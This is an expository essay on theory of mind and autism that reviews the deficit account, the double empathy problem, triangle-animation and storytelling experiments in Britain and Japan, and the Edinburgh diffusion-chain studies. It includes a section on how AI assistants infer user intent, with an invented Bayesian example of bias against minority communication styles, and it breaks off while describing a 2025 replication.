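# Whose minds AI theory of mind models, and who gets misread

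## What it means to read a mind, for a person and for a machine

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, wishes, intentions and feelings to others. It lets someone see that a friend can be mistaken without lying, or that a guest who glances at her watch may be bored rather than in a hurry. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper that asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Other researchers then asked at what age children develop the capacity and whether some never do. Mentalizing is using this capacity to infer what a particular person thinks, wants or feels. People do this all day, often less accurately with someone whose culture or style of thinking differs from their own. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now make similar inferences about their users, and they have learned mostly from the majority's ways of speaking.

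Some clinicians use "mentalization" more broadly. *Beyond Theory of Mind* (Riccioni, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a family of processes that includes a person's grasp of their own feelings and a parent's reading of a child. A narrower distinction is more useful for studying misreading. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* (Conway, Catmur and Bird, 2019) separates the ability to represent a mental state at all from the ability to get its content right. Someone who decides that a quiet colleague is angry, when the colleague is only tired, has represented a mental state but got its content wrong. Researchers usually define theory of mind as the first ability but, as Conway and colleagues point out, test people on the second.

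A neurotype is a broad style of brain development and thinking, such as autistic or non-autistic. Clinicians diagnose autism from differences in social communication together with focused interests and repetitive behaviour. Roughly 1% of people are autistic, according to a survey cited in *More on the ontological status of autism and double empathy* (Chown, 2014).

### The false-belief test and the deficit account

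The best-known test of theory of mind is a short play with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. To give it, the child has to predict Sally's action from a belief the child knows is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble was, without thinking about what Sally believed. Most five-year-olds pass, while most three-year-olds point to the box.

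Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, gave this test to 20 autistic children, and 16 failed. Children with Down syndrome passed despite lower IQ scores, so general intellectual disability could not explain the failures. Baron-Cohen and colleagues inferred a specific cognitive deficit that might account for a crucial part of the social impairment in autism. According to this deficit account, which became popularly known as "mind blindness", autistic people have social difficulties because their own mentalizing is impaired.

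Another possible explanation was that autistic children struggled to resist pointing to where they knew the marble was. Saxe (2008), in *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, describes the control task that researchers used to check this. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the object in its first place before Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the object will be in the picture. The task has the same logic and the same temptation to point at the real location, but the outdated record is a photograph rather than a belief. Two research groups, testing separate samples, found that autistic children passed the photograph version and failed the belief version. This was good evidence for the deficit account, and it helps explain why so many psychologists accepted it.

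Later evidence has been much weaker. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) collects attempts to repeat the founding studies. In one founding study, children arranged pictures into a story that made sense only in terms of a character's intentions, and the autistic group scored 1.7 standard deviations below the comparison group. Four other teams repeated the procedure, and their pooled gap was 0.04. For a test built on short stories about bluffs, jokes and white lies, the gap shrank from 1.7 to 0.23. Vocabulary predicted children's false-belief scores better than an autism diagnosis did, and deaf children and children with language impairments often failed too. Scores on different tests also correlate weakly. Across 27 samples, the correlation between the short-story test and a popular test of reading emotion from photographs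 of eyes averaged 0.09, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both measure one underlying ability.

Autistic people do seem to score moderately lower on average on some theory of mind tasks, but the evidence does not seem to support the claim that they all lack theory of mind. *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions*, a December 2025 meta-analysis of tasks that use still pictures, puts autistic groups about half a standard deviation below healthy comparison groups (g = −0.505). The gaps for obsessive-compulsive disorder (−0.613) and schizophrenia (−0.960) are larger, so whatever these tasks measure, difficulty with it is not specific to autism. The scores of autistic and comparison groups also overlap a lot. If both follow a bell curve of the same width, about three in ten autistic people score above the comparison group's average.

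The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026) that when autistic people passed a test, defenders of the account called the test too easy and made a harder one, or widened "theory of mind" to include eye contact and social motivation. A theory is no longer scientific if no result can count against it. That criticism seems right about the strong claim, but results can count against the modest claim of an average difference, and on several tasks they have.

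Another difficulty is deciding which answers are correct. Conway and colleagues consider what happens in the marble test if Sally is suspicious. She may guess that Anne has taken her marble and go straight to the box, and a child who predicted this would be marked wrong. The correct answer depends on what sort of mind Sally has, but test-takers are told nothing about her character and are all supposed to imagine her the same way. The problem is worse on tests of subtler mental states, because the designers often decide the right answer by consensus. CRAE's *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, an autism research centre's summary of a 2025 review by Long, Catmur and Bird, describes one remedy, the Interview Task. Participants watch people who are not actors go through a practice job interview, and the researchers score each guess against what the people in the interview reported.

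### The double empathy problem

Who counts as a poor mind reader may depend on whose mind is being read. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, developed this idea in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), where he defined the double empathy problem as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". The more differently two people perceive the world, the wider the break between them. The problem is double because both people experience it, so it belongs to their interaction rather than to either person.

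Milton borrows the term "natural attitude" from phenomenology to describe the everyday assumption that the social world simply is as one takes it to be. Conversations that break this assumption are rare and jarring for non-autistic people, while autistic people have them daily and often find them traumatic. A non-autistic person can also easily restore their own natural attitude by labelling the other person as the one with the problem, but this does not help the person labelled.

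Milton grants that autistic people often lack insight into non-autistic perceptions and culture, and he accepts that neurological differences may lead people to socialize differently. He objects to counting only autistic people's failures to understand the other group. He writes that non-autistic people's guesses about autistic people are often wildly inaccurate, and that they feel invasive when the guesser ignores the other person's protests. He adds that many autistic people may understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them, since autistic people have to live in that society, while few non-autistic people need to understand an autistic mind unless a relative is autistic.

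The 2012 article is a short theoretical piece with no experiments. Milton, Waldock and Keates (2023), in *Autism and the ‘double empathy problem’*, acknowledge that the idea began in personal introspection and qualitative accounts. They also argue against the deficit account. If only autistic people had the deficit, non-autistic people should understand autistic behaviour easily, yet people keep writing books and holding conferences to explain the "enigma" of autism. The argument is suggestive but does not settle much, because a defender of the deficit account could reply that a person who mentalizes in an unusual way will behave in unusual ways, which anyone would find hard to read. Experiments are needed to decide between the two accounts, and researchers still dispute how well the existing ones support the double empathy problem.

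### From what is said to what is meant

Misreading of this kind does so much damage because ordinary talk depends on mentalizing at nearly every step. Suppose a host says to the last guest, "I have an early start tomorrow." The guest is supposed to work out that the host is mentioning this because they want to go to bed, and that the host expects the guest to see this. A guest whose friends would say "please go home now" may hear only a remark about the morning and ask what the early start is for.

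The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this kind of inference, and Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed it into relevance theory. Williams, Wharton and Jagoe (2021), in *Mutual (Mis)understanding*, use the theory to explain misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic speakers. In relevance theory, an utterance is more relevant the larger its effect on the hearer and the less mental effort it takes to understand. Speaking to someone implies that the effort will be worth it, so the hearer looks for a meaning that would make it so. Which meaning comes easily depends on what the hearer has noticed, remembers and takes for granted. Speaker and hearer therefore need assumptions that they share and know they share.

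On this view, communication fails when either person wrongly believes that the other shares an assumption. Williams and colleagues think this is likely to happen between autistic and non-autistic people because autistic people often differ in sensory experience and attention. Monotropism, a theory of autism, holds that autistic people focus intensely on a few things at a time. An autistic person may therefore barely notice something outside that focus that is obvious to the other person, so the two start from different assumptions even though they follow the same rules of conversation.

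Their own data are a reason not to take this too far. Eight autistic adults each had three conversations of about ten minutes about loneliness: one with someone they knew, one with a non-autistic stranger and one with an autistic stranger. Williams and colleagues expected misunderstandings in the mixed pairs but found high mutual understanding in every kind of pair, although conversations between two autistic people had more flow and rapport. With eight people and a friendly topic, the study can't show how common breakdowns are elsewhere, but it does suggest that people with ten minutes and some goodwill can repair many misunderstandings.

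Someone in a conversation can ask questions, rephrase and watch the other person's reaction, whereas someone taking a test can only watch. López (2022), in *Commentary on Autism and the double‐empathy problem*, argues that understanding gained by interacting differs in kind from understanding gained by observing. The paper cites an experiment in which people stopped preferring to look at faces once experimenters told them the video was live. So a person's score as an observer may not be a good predictor of how they do in conversation.

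### What an AI assistant infers

An AI assistant is in the position of a listener. A user pastes in a job application and types "Fix this." The user may want the spelling corrected or the whole letter rewritten, and may be irritated or merely brief. Intent inference is the assistant's estimate of what a user means or is trying to achieve. Any answer depends on some reading of the request, even if the assistant never states that reading and nothing in the software resembles a human belief about the user. Researchers have also tested language models on false-belief stories, but answering questions that have a fixed answer key is a different task from working out what a particular user wants.

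Most of an assistant's expectations come from its training text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, and to predict replies well, the model has to learn what people usually mean by what they write. Most of the examples it learns from are of common ways of speaking. If short, blunt sentences in that text appear mainly in quarrels, the model will associate them with anger, even when a user writes that way about everything.

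Developers then adjust the model using human ratings. Raters compare answers to the same message, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. When a message is ambiguous, raters tend to prefer the answer that fits their own interpretation, so the model also picks up their habits of interpretation. Finally, developers and the businesses that use their models write instructions before any conversation begins. A model told that its users are hospital pharmacists should treat a question about lethal doses as routine, while one told to watch for people in distress should treat it as more worrying.

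An assistant usually can't see the user's face or hear their tone of voice. Like a person, it can ask what the user meant, but it has a reason to ask only if its first estimate is uncertain.

### A model of misreading, with invented numbers

A standard formula from probability theory, Bayes' rule, describes what any hearer in this position has to do, human or machine:

P(intention | message) ∝ P(message | intention) × P(intention)

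The left side is the probability of an intention once the message has arrived. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is how often people with that intention send such a message. The second, the prior, is how common the intention is to begin with. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities, the hearer multiplies the two factors for each possible intention, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The formula is useful even if people and language models don't do this arithmetic. It gives the best possible guess for a hearer with given expectations, so we can use it to separate bad reasoning from bad expectations.

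In an invented example, a blunt message arrives from a writer who is either hostile or just plain-spoken. One message in ten is hostile, so the prior for hostile is 0.1, and hostile writers are blunt half the time. Among the majority, writers who mean no harm soften what they say and are blunt in only 5% of their messages. Multiplying each rate of bluntness by its prior gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for hostile and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for plain-spoken. The probability that the message is hostile is therefore 0.05 / 0.095, or about 0.53.

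If the writer instead belongs to a minority who speak directly and are blunt in 40% of their harmless messages, the product for "plain" rises to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability of hostility falls to 0.05 / 0.41, or about 0.12. The words and the rate of hostility are the same for both groups. The probability differs only because this group is blunt more often when it means no harm, which makes bluntness weaker evidence of hostility.

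If 2% of writers in a population belong to the minority, a reader who learns from everyone's messages together ends up with a figure close to the majority's. The counts for 10,000 messages show why.

| | Majority writers | Minority writers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Hostile and blunt | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Plain and blunt | 441 | 72 | 513 |
| Probability that a blunt message is hostile | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

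The reader assigns every blunt message a 0.49 probability of being hostile. That is correct for the population as a whole, where 500 of the 1,013 blunt messages are hostile, so an evaluator who checked the reader's average accuracy would find nothing to correct. But the figure is four times too high for minority writers. If the reader responds warily whenever the probability of hostility passes 0.4, as a system designed to catch threats might well do, it will respond warily to 5% of the majority's harmless messages and 40% of the minority's. Minority writers, who are 2% of the population, then receive 14% of the mistakes.

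This reader needs information about the writer, not better arithmetic. If the reader learns that the writer belongs to the direct-speaking group, the reader gets the right answer, 0.12. A record of the writer's habits helps almost as much. Three earlier blunt but harmless messages raise the probability that the writer is a direct speaker from 2% to about 91%, if each message is independent of the others, and the estimate for the next blunt message is then 0.13. Human listeners do something like this with dialect. Conway and colleagues cite evidence that people who hear a word with different main meanings in British and American English first identify the speaker's dialect and then interpret the word accordingly. They propose that people place each mind they meet in a "Mind-space", whose dimensions are traits such as suspiciousness or memory, and that accuracy depends on having met enough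 minds of the relevant kind.

Knowing the writer's group can also do harm if the reader has the wrong prior for that group. A reader who learns that the writer is a direct speaker, and wrongly believes that 30% of direct speakers' messages are hostile, will put the probability that this message is hostile at 0.35, even with the right likelihoods.

### Misreading in both directions

Misreading also happens in the other direction. Suppose a direct speaker receives a blunt message from a majority writer and judges it by how often direct speakers are blunt. The direct speaker puts the probability of hostility at 0.12, when the right answer is 0.53, and so misses real hostility. The majority reader sees hostility in the minority's messages where there is mostly none. Neither makes a mistake in reasoning, but each applies their own group's likelihoods to a member of the other. This is the double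 empathy problem in its simplest form, and it requires no deficit on either side.

The same numbers show why the deficit account looked so convincing. A reader who could infer nothing from a message's wording would fall back on the prior and put the chance of hostility at 0.10. The direct speaker, who reads wording well by the standards of direct speakers, put it at 0.12. An experimenter who tested them only on messages from majority writers could hardly tell the two apart, and most tests of theory of mind have used characters written by non-autistic researchers. To separate the accounts, an experimenter needs autistic people both as readers and as the people being read.

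The model is also consistent with Milton's view that the burden is unequal. If people in the invented population meet at random, 98% of a minority member's encounters are with the majority, while only 2% of a majority member's encounters are with the minority. The minority member therefore has constant opportunities to learn how the majority speaks. Chown similarly argues that the public signs from which people learn to read minds are the majority's, so they help autistic people understand non-autistic people, but nothing comparable helps non-autistic people understand autistic people. He imagines a world in which 99% of people are autistic, and suspects that the few non-autistic people there would be no better at reading one another than autistic people are in this one.

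That last suspicion complicates the test. If people learn likelihoods from practice rather than from their own neurotype, autistic people who grew up among non-autistic people may have no advantage in reading other autistic people. Chown doubts that they currently read one another as well as non-autistic people do. An experiment that found no such advantage would count against the simple version of mutual misreading, in which each side reads its own kind best, but not against the version based on practice. Supporters of the double empathy problem need to say beforehand which version they are testing, or they will be open to the charge that LaCroix makes against the deficit account.

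## How well observers read autistic people, in Britain and in Japan

Psychologists have long tested autistic people's mentalizing with short films of two moving triangles. To most viewers, one triangle seems to coax or mock the other. Researchers ask viewers what happened and count a description as appropriate if it matches what the film's maker meant to show. Autistic viewers have tended to give fewer appropriate descriptions, and researchers took this as evidence for the deficit account. But a non-autistic graphic artist designed the standard films, and a viewer who would have moved the triangles differently to show coaxing could score badly for that reason alone.

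To check this, experimenters can have autistic and non-autistic people make the films as well as watch them. On the deficit account, autistic viewers should score lower whoever made the film. On the simple version of mutual misreading, each group should score best on films made by its own members. Autistic people's films could also be harder for everyone to read, which neither account predicts.

### The British experiment of 2016

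Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Takes Two*, asked participants to act out the words "coaxing", "mocking", "seducing" and "surprising" by moving two cardboard triangles on a table top with magnets from underneath. For each word, participants had a minute to think, described their plan aloud, and then performed it for about 30 seconds under a camera. Several months later, 24 non-autistic and 22 autistic adults, similar in age and IQ, each watched 48 of the films. Autistic people had made half of them, and no one saw their own. Viewers rated every film from 1 to 50 on how far it showed each of the four words. Their score was the rating for the intended word minus the average rating for the other three, so someone who couldn't tell the words apart would score about zero.

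Non-autistic viewers scored about 2.9 points higher on films by non-autistic people than on films by autistic people, a moderate effect (d = 0.66, or 0.66 standard deviations). For autistic viewers the gap was about half a point, which could easily be chance. The task was hard, with average scores of 7.1 for films by non-autistic people and 5.5 for films by autistic people, out of a possible 49. The difference between the two groups of viewers was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), so the result needed repeating.

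In a follow-up, other non-autistic people understood the autistic participants' spoken plans as well as they understood anyone else's, so the ideas were harder to follow only as movement. The movements in autistic participants' films had more jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when a movement is abrupt. Edey and colleagues argue that people interpret movements partly by how they would move themselves, and that non-autistic viewers' own way of moving was therefore a poorer guide to autistic people's films.

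By that argument, autistic viewers should have read autistic people's films best, but they didn't. Edey and colleagues offer two explanations. Autistic people may move in more varied ways, so their own movements would be a poor guide to each other's. Or they may have learned to read both styles from a lifetime of watching non-autistic people. The second explanation is the practice-based version of mutual misreading, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the first.

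### The same task in two countries

Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, repeated the experiment with 25 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults in the UK, and 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic adults in Japan. One of their preregistered predictions was that Japanese non-autistic viewers would have the same trouble with autistic people's films as British non-autistic viewers.

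Participants animated six words by dragging two triangles across a tablet, which recorded their finger positions 60 times a second. Three of the words, "arguing", "surprising" and "teasing", involve trying to affect another's state of mind, while "following", "searching" and "dancing" require only action. On average 3.4 months later, each participant watched 144 films, 36 from each group, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely each film was to show each of the six words. The score was again the rating for the right word minus the average for the others. A viewer who rated a teasing film 70 for "teasing" and an average of 20 for the other five words would score 50.

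The table gives the results for the three mental-state words when people watched films from their own country. The averages for viewers watching their own group are calculated from the other published estimates. The interval in the last column has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, given the statistical model.

| Viewers | Films by non-autistic people | Films by autistic people | Difference (95% interval) |
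|---|---|---|---|
| British, non-autistic | 22.6 | 15.5 | −7.1 (−15.6 to 1.4) |
| British, autistic | 14.3 | 10.2 | −4.1 (−14.0 to 5.7) |
| Japanese, non-autistic | 32.1 | 32.3 | 0.2 (−8.6 to 9.2) |
| Japanese, autistic | 38.4 | 35.2 | −3.2 (−12.6 to 6.5) |

British non-autistic viewers scored about 7 points lower when the film-maker was autistic, although the interval just includes zero. When Schuster and colleagues added the three action words, the estimated difference rose to 8.6 points and the interval no longer included zero. They count this as a replication of the 2016 result, which seems fair. But viewers had about as much trouble recognizing dancing as teasing in an autistic person's triangles. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that the task may therefore measure something more general than mentalizing, such as how people process motion.

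The British difficulty has been described as running both ways because each group did about equally well with the other's films, with averages of 14.3 for autistic viewers and 15.5 for non-autistic viewers. But autistic viewers did not read their own group best, and their average for films by autistic people was the lowest in the British data. Both groups scored lower on autistic people's films, and their drops differed by only 3 points, with an interval from −4.3 to 10.4. The British averages look more like two separate effects added together, with autistic people's films harder for both groups and autistic viewers somewhat less accurate with all films. The deficit account predicts the second effect.

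Neither effect appeared in Japan. Non-autistic viewers read both kinds of film equally well, and autistic viewers, if anything, scored higher than non-autistic ones. When Schuster and colleagues compared viewers across the films from both countries, Japanese autistic adults outscored British non-autistic adults by 8 points and British autistic adults by nearly 14, though these comparisons were not planned. But the Japanese sample is small, and its interval for non-autistic viewers extends down to −8.6, so a loss as large as the British one could still exist in Japan.

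### How much movement explains

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether people are best at reading others who move like them. For each film, they calculated the difference between its average jerk and the viewer's own when animating the same word. Among British viewers, scores were about 2 points lower for each standard deviation increase in this difference, and this did not detectably depend on whether the viewer was autistic. Among Japanese viewers, the difference did not affect scores. Similar movement therefore seems to help a little in Britain, but the 2-point effect is small compared with the 7-point gap.

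This time autistic participants did not move with more jerk on average, so that part of the 2016 result did not replicate. In Britain, where autistic people's films were harder to read, autistic participants varied more from one another than non-autistic participants did, while in Japan, where their films were not harder to read, the two groups varied about equally. Schuster and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the fact, and it rests on six values per group, one for each word, but other research is consistent with it. In an experiment by Rebecca Brewer and colleagues that used photographs of faces, autistic observers were as poor as non-autistic ones at recognizing autistic people's expressions. *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which autistic and non-autistic people learned about others'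 preferences in much the same way, but autistic people's preferences were more varied and so harder to predict.

If this is right, the double empathy problem in its simplest form leaves out how much autistic people differ from one another. In the blunt-message model, a reader who learned that the writer was a direct speaker could correct the mistake, because direct speakers resembled one another. A reader can infer less from someone's membership in a more varied group. Knowing that someone is autistic would then help less than knowing that person's own habits, and other autistic people would have no special advantage in reading them.

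### Why Japan might differ

Schuster and colleagues suggest that the Japanese result may reflect camouflaging. Stigma around autism appears to be stronger in Japan, so autistic adults there may be used to hiding their traits and may have moved the triangles as they thought non-autistic people would. But Japanese autistic people report less camouflaging than autistic people in many Western countries, so this explanation works only if they do it without noticing. Schuster and colleagues also suggest that autistic and non-autistic people may be more alike in Japan than in Britain, since the general population in Japan scores higher on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ), a questionnaire about autistic traits. But Japanese conversation leaves much unsaid, which many autistic people find difficult, and most studies report higher rates of autism diagnosis in Japan than in the UK.

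Schuster and colleagues lean towards an explanation based on the task. Seeing intentions in triangles means treating objects as if they had minds, and people in Japan get plenty of practice at this from Shinto tradition, anime and the mascots found throughout public life. All the Japanese autistic participants were receiving regular clinical care for persistent difficulties with social communication, so a person could evidently do well with triangles and still find social communication hard. I expect this kind of practice to make people better at interpreting the films, but it doesn't obviously explain why British autistic viewers also scored 8 points higher on films by Japanese autistic people than on films by British ones. Perhaps people who have watched a lot of animation are also better at making it.

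Schuster and colleagues also recruited autistic participants differently in the two countries, from clinics in Japan and through mailing lists and social media in Britain. The British autistic group was on average seven years older than the British non-autistic group, and the Japanese autistic group had an average IQ eight points below its comparison group. The researchers found that age did not change the main results, and lower IQ can hardly explain why Japanese autistic viewers did so well. Recruitment is a bigger concern because it could produce a difference between the countries unrelated to culture.

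### Guessing what filmed people feel

*Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 study in which Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people as they heard a joke, heard a story, received compliments or waited. Non-autistic viewers watched the clips without sound and guessed which of the four had happened. They did significantly worse when the person in the clip was autistic. Yet in three of the four situations they rated autistic people as just as expressive as non-autistic people, so blank faces were not the main problem. No autistic viewers took part, so the study did not test how well autistic people read either group.

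Cheang and colleagues showed 81 adults from the general population clips with sound, in which people talked about a neutral event and events that had made them angry, afraid, happy or sad. The viewers continuously rated how strongly the narrator was feeling the emotion. Empathic accuracy was the correlation between these ratings and the narrator's own. For happy stories it averaged 0.87 with non-autistic narrators and 0.78 with autistic ones, and for sad stories 0.91 and 0.86. It did not differ significantly for anger, fear or the neutral story. Viewers named the emotion equally well for both groups of narrators.

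This effect is modest and may not generalize, because only two autistic and two non-autistic people narrated the clips. Adding viewers makes the estimate for those four narrators more precise, but it can't show whether other autistic people would be equally hard to read. The experiment also tested only how the general population reads autistic people, and Cheang and colleagues did not ask whether any of the viewers were autistic. But they found that viewers with high AQ scores were no better than the rest at reading autistic narrators, which is weak evidence against an in-group advantage.

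A 2026 preprint, *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, tested how well autistic and non-autistic people read each other, with more storytellers and more viewers. Five autistic and five non-autistic storytellers described events from their lives and rated their own emotions. Then 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic people each watched one storyteller from each group and rated how positive or negative the storyteller felt, along with 12 specific emotions. Neither the viewer's neurotype nor the storyteller's had a significant overall effect on accuracy. Autistic viewers were relatively better with autistic storytellers when rating positive and negative feeling, but this effect was very small (d = 0.13) and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

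The preprint calls this partial support for the double empathy problem. I think that is generous, because the experiment did not find that non-autistic viewers read autistic storytellers significantly worse, which is the best-supported prediction in the earlier work. The results also fit poorly with the deficit account, because autistic viewers were not significantly less accurate either. They nonetheless reported much less empathy than non-autistic viewers (d = −0.67), so they may have underestimated themselves.

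### First impressions, and what changes in a transcript

Being hard to read may also make a person less liked. Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019), in *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, showed the clips from Sheppard's 2016 study to new non-autistic viewers, who rated the autistic people less favourably. People whose reactions were easier to read got more favourable ratings, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.63 in two experiments. This held whether or not the person was autistic. In the second experiment, viewers still preferred the non-autistic people after being told what had happened to the person in the clip, so failing to guess the event can't fully explain the lower ratings. Another factor, such as unfamiliar timing or expression, may make a person both harder to read and less appealing.

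Observers form less favourable first impressions of autistic people than of non-autistic people, and this is among the more consistent findings in this area. *First Impressions Towards Autistic People* (2025), a meta-analysis of 221 effects from 21 articles, found the difference whether observers saw photographs, heard recordings or watched video with or without sound. The differences were typically moderate to large, and were larger for liking and perceived social skill than for judgements of personality. There was some evidence that observers who knew more about autism, or had had better contact with autistic people, responded differently.

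Observers generally formed less favourable impressions of autistic people, except when they read transcripts without seeing or hearing the speaker. This fits the follow-up to the 2016 triangle experiment, in which non-autistic people understood autistic participants' spoken plans as well as other participants'. Much of the disadvantage seems to come from movement, expression and voice rather than from the words themselves.

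The transcript result is a reason to expect less bias when an assistant reads only text than when it sees video, but not to assume that there is none. Liking someone is different from working out what they want, and a reader could find two writers equally likeable but still take one writer's literal question as a complaint. People may also write differently when they type a request than when they speak to a researcher, and an assistant may have learned associations with short or blunt sentences that these observers didn't have. The result gives no reason to expect less bias from assistants that listen to a user's voice.

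### What people believe about their own mindreading

Autistic people often say that they understand one another better than they understand non-autistic people. In *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023) surveyed 139 autistic and 209 non-autistic adults. Of the autistic participants, 44 identified as autistic without a formal diagnosis. Each participant rated statements such as "I can read people's intentions in their faces" twice, once worded about autistic people and once about non-autistic people.

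Autistic and non-autistic people each believed they were better at reading members of their own group than members of the other. The gap was 0.69 standard deviations for non-autistic people and 0.54 for autistic people. Both groups also thought their own members read them better than the other group did. Non-autistic people seemed to rate their ability to read autistic people somewhat higher than autistic people rated it, although the survey did not allow a direct statistical comparison.

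These beliefs fit the double empathy problem better than the experimental results do, since neither triangle study found that autistic viewers read autistic people best. The beliefs may be wrong. Sheppard and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-autistic people's ratings on this scale were unrelated to their scores on tests of reading faces, voices and personality. Or the tests may not measure what people mean by understanding someone, which may include feeling at ease or being able to ask questions in a live conversation. I find the second explanation plausible, but the survey can't establish it. Even mistaken beliefs could matter if they lead people to avoid one another.

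### Evidence for differences on the autistic side

Many researchers think autistic people find mentalizing harder on average, which can be true even if non-autistic people also misread them. *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?*, a reply to LaCroix's criticism of the deficit account, argues that rejecting the hypothesis means ignoring a "staggering number of meta-analyses" covering more than 40 years of research. The reply's conclusion is about averages, which makes it more modest than some earlier papers, quoted by Gernsbacher and Yergeau, that called theory of mind difficulties "universal" among autistic people.

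The largest meta-analysis of social functioning in autism appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. According to Peking University's *PKU Research Reveals Hierarchical Structure of Social Functioning Differences in Autism* (2026), the analysis sorted 22 components of social functioning into five domains: motor skills, emotion, inference, motivation and complex skills. Differences in motivation appeared first, at around six months of age. Being misunderstood can hardly have caused a difference that early, though social motivation is not the same as mentalizing. The researchers also think that autistic people can improve with age as they learn from experience and find ways to compensate.

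Smaller studies have controlled for some other possible explanations, such as weaker language skills. *Characterization of implicit and explicit mind-reading in children with autism* compared autistic children with typically developing children at the same language level, and the autistic children did worse on five of six tasks. The sample was small, and the groups did not differ on one measure of implicit false-belief understanding. Rashidi, Oliver and colleagues (2026) found that people with autism and people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders performed similarly on both simple and complex social tasks. Other cognitive abilities were less affected in autism, so a general cognitive difficulty seems unlikely to explain the autistic participants' social scores. *Specific Brain Activity During Theory of Mind Tasks in Autistic Individuals* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis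 of brain imaging, suggests that autistic people process information differently during these tasks rather than lacking the core ability.

The lower average scores therefore look real to me, but their meaning is less clear. *Recent Advances and New Directions in Measuring Theory of Mind* points out that even the actors and scriptwriters in video tests are neurotypical, meaning not autistic, so the tests don't fully measure either group's ability. When tests are scored by consensus, viewers also lose marks for disagreeing with the majority, even if the majority is wrong.

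The British triangle scores show what such tests leave out. If Schuster and colleagues had used only films by non-autistic people, they would have found that autistic viewers scored about 8 points lower, but not that non-autistic viewers lost 7 points when the film-maker was autistic. A meta-analysis of a hundred experiments with only non-autistic film-makers would estimate the 8-point gap more precisely but could not measure the 7-point drop, because pooling studies averages out their random errors but not a bias they all share.

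British autistic viewers were still about 5 points behind non-autistic viewers when the films were by autistic people. There was no such gap in Japan, and the 2026 preprint found no significant gap when storytellers rated their own emotions. So whether there is a gap, and how large it is, seems to depend heavily on the task and on who took part.

Scoring viewers against the storyteller's own account avoids letting the majority decide the right answer, but that account may be inaccurate. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, or trouble identifying and describing their own emotions. If a storyteller with alexithymia rates a feeling inaccurately, a viewer who reads it correctly will score lower. Cheang and colleagues did not measure alexithymia in their storytellers, so inaccurate self-ratings could partly explain why empathy for autistic people looked poor.

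## Do autistic and non-autistic people communicate worse with each other?

The people who judged triangles and storytellers could only watch. To measure how much information people convey when they can talk to each other, researchers can use a diffusion chain, which works like the game of Telephone. One person tells a story to a second, the second tells it to a third, and the experimenter counts how many details remain after each step.

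### The Edinburgh chains of 2020

In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) ran nine chains of eight adults at the University of Edinburgh. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between non-autistic and autistic people, starting with a non-autistic person. A researcher read the first person in each chain a surreal story about a bear, with 30 details, and left the room. The first person told the story to the second, and so on until the eighth person heard it. Everyone knew which type of chain they were in.

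The all-autistic chains should lose the most detail if autistic people communicate poorly with everyone, whereas the mixed chains should lose the most if the trouble comes from a mismatch between neurotypes. On average, people passed on 12.4 details in non-autistic chains, 13.0 in autistic chains and 8.9 in mixed chains. The double empathy problem predicts this pattern, and the paper became one of the best-known pieces of evidence for that theory.

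The evidence was weaker than a sample of 72 would usually provide, because the participants' scores depended on each other. Nobody can pass on a detail that never reached them, so one forgetful person early in a chain lowers the score of everyone after. The main analysis still treated the participants as 72 independent cases, though there were only three chains of each type. In two of the three mixed chains, the first person passed on 15 details, while the first person in every other chain passed on at least 18.

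Those two people were non-autistic and had heard the story from the researcher, so they can't have misunderstood an autistic speaker. They may have remembered less. Crompton and colleagues suggest that they may have been anxious about talking to an autistic person, or may have simplified the story to be helpful. If they did simplify it, autistic people would be getting less information from people who meant well.

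Crompton and colleagues also scored each person against the first person in their own chain, to allow for the poor start. The mixed chains still came last, averaging 52%, against 59% for non-autistic and 64% for autistic chains. The paper describes the mixed chains as losing details faster, but its regression doesn't show this. The mixed chains lost about 1.6 details per step and the non-autistic chains about 2.2. When the scores were expressed as percentages, the rates of loss did not differ detectably. The mixed chains seem to have fallen behind in the first few retellings and then stayed behind.

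### The replication of 2025

The same group repeated the experiment with many more people, in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. A journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the results were in, which makes it harder for researchers to choose their analysis afterwards or leave a disappointing result unpublished. According to Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre's *Communication between autistic and non-autistic people* (2024), a briefing from the Edinburgh team, there were 54 groups of six, 18 of each type. The researchers told only two-thirds of the groups whether their partners were autistic.

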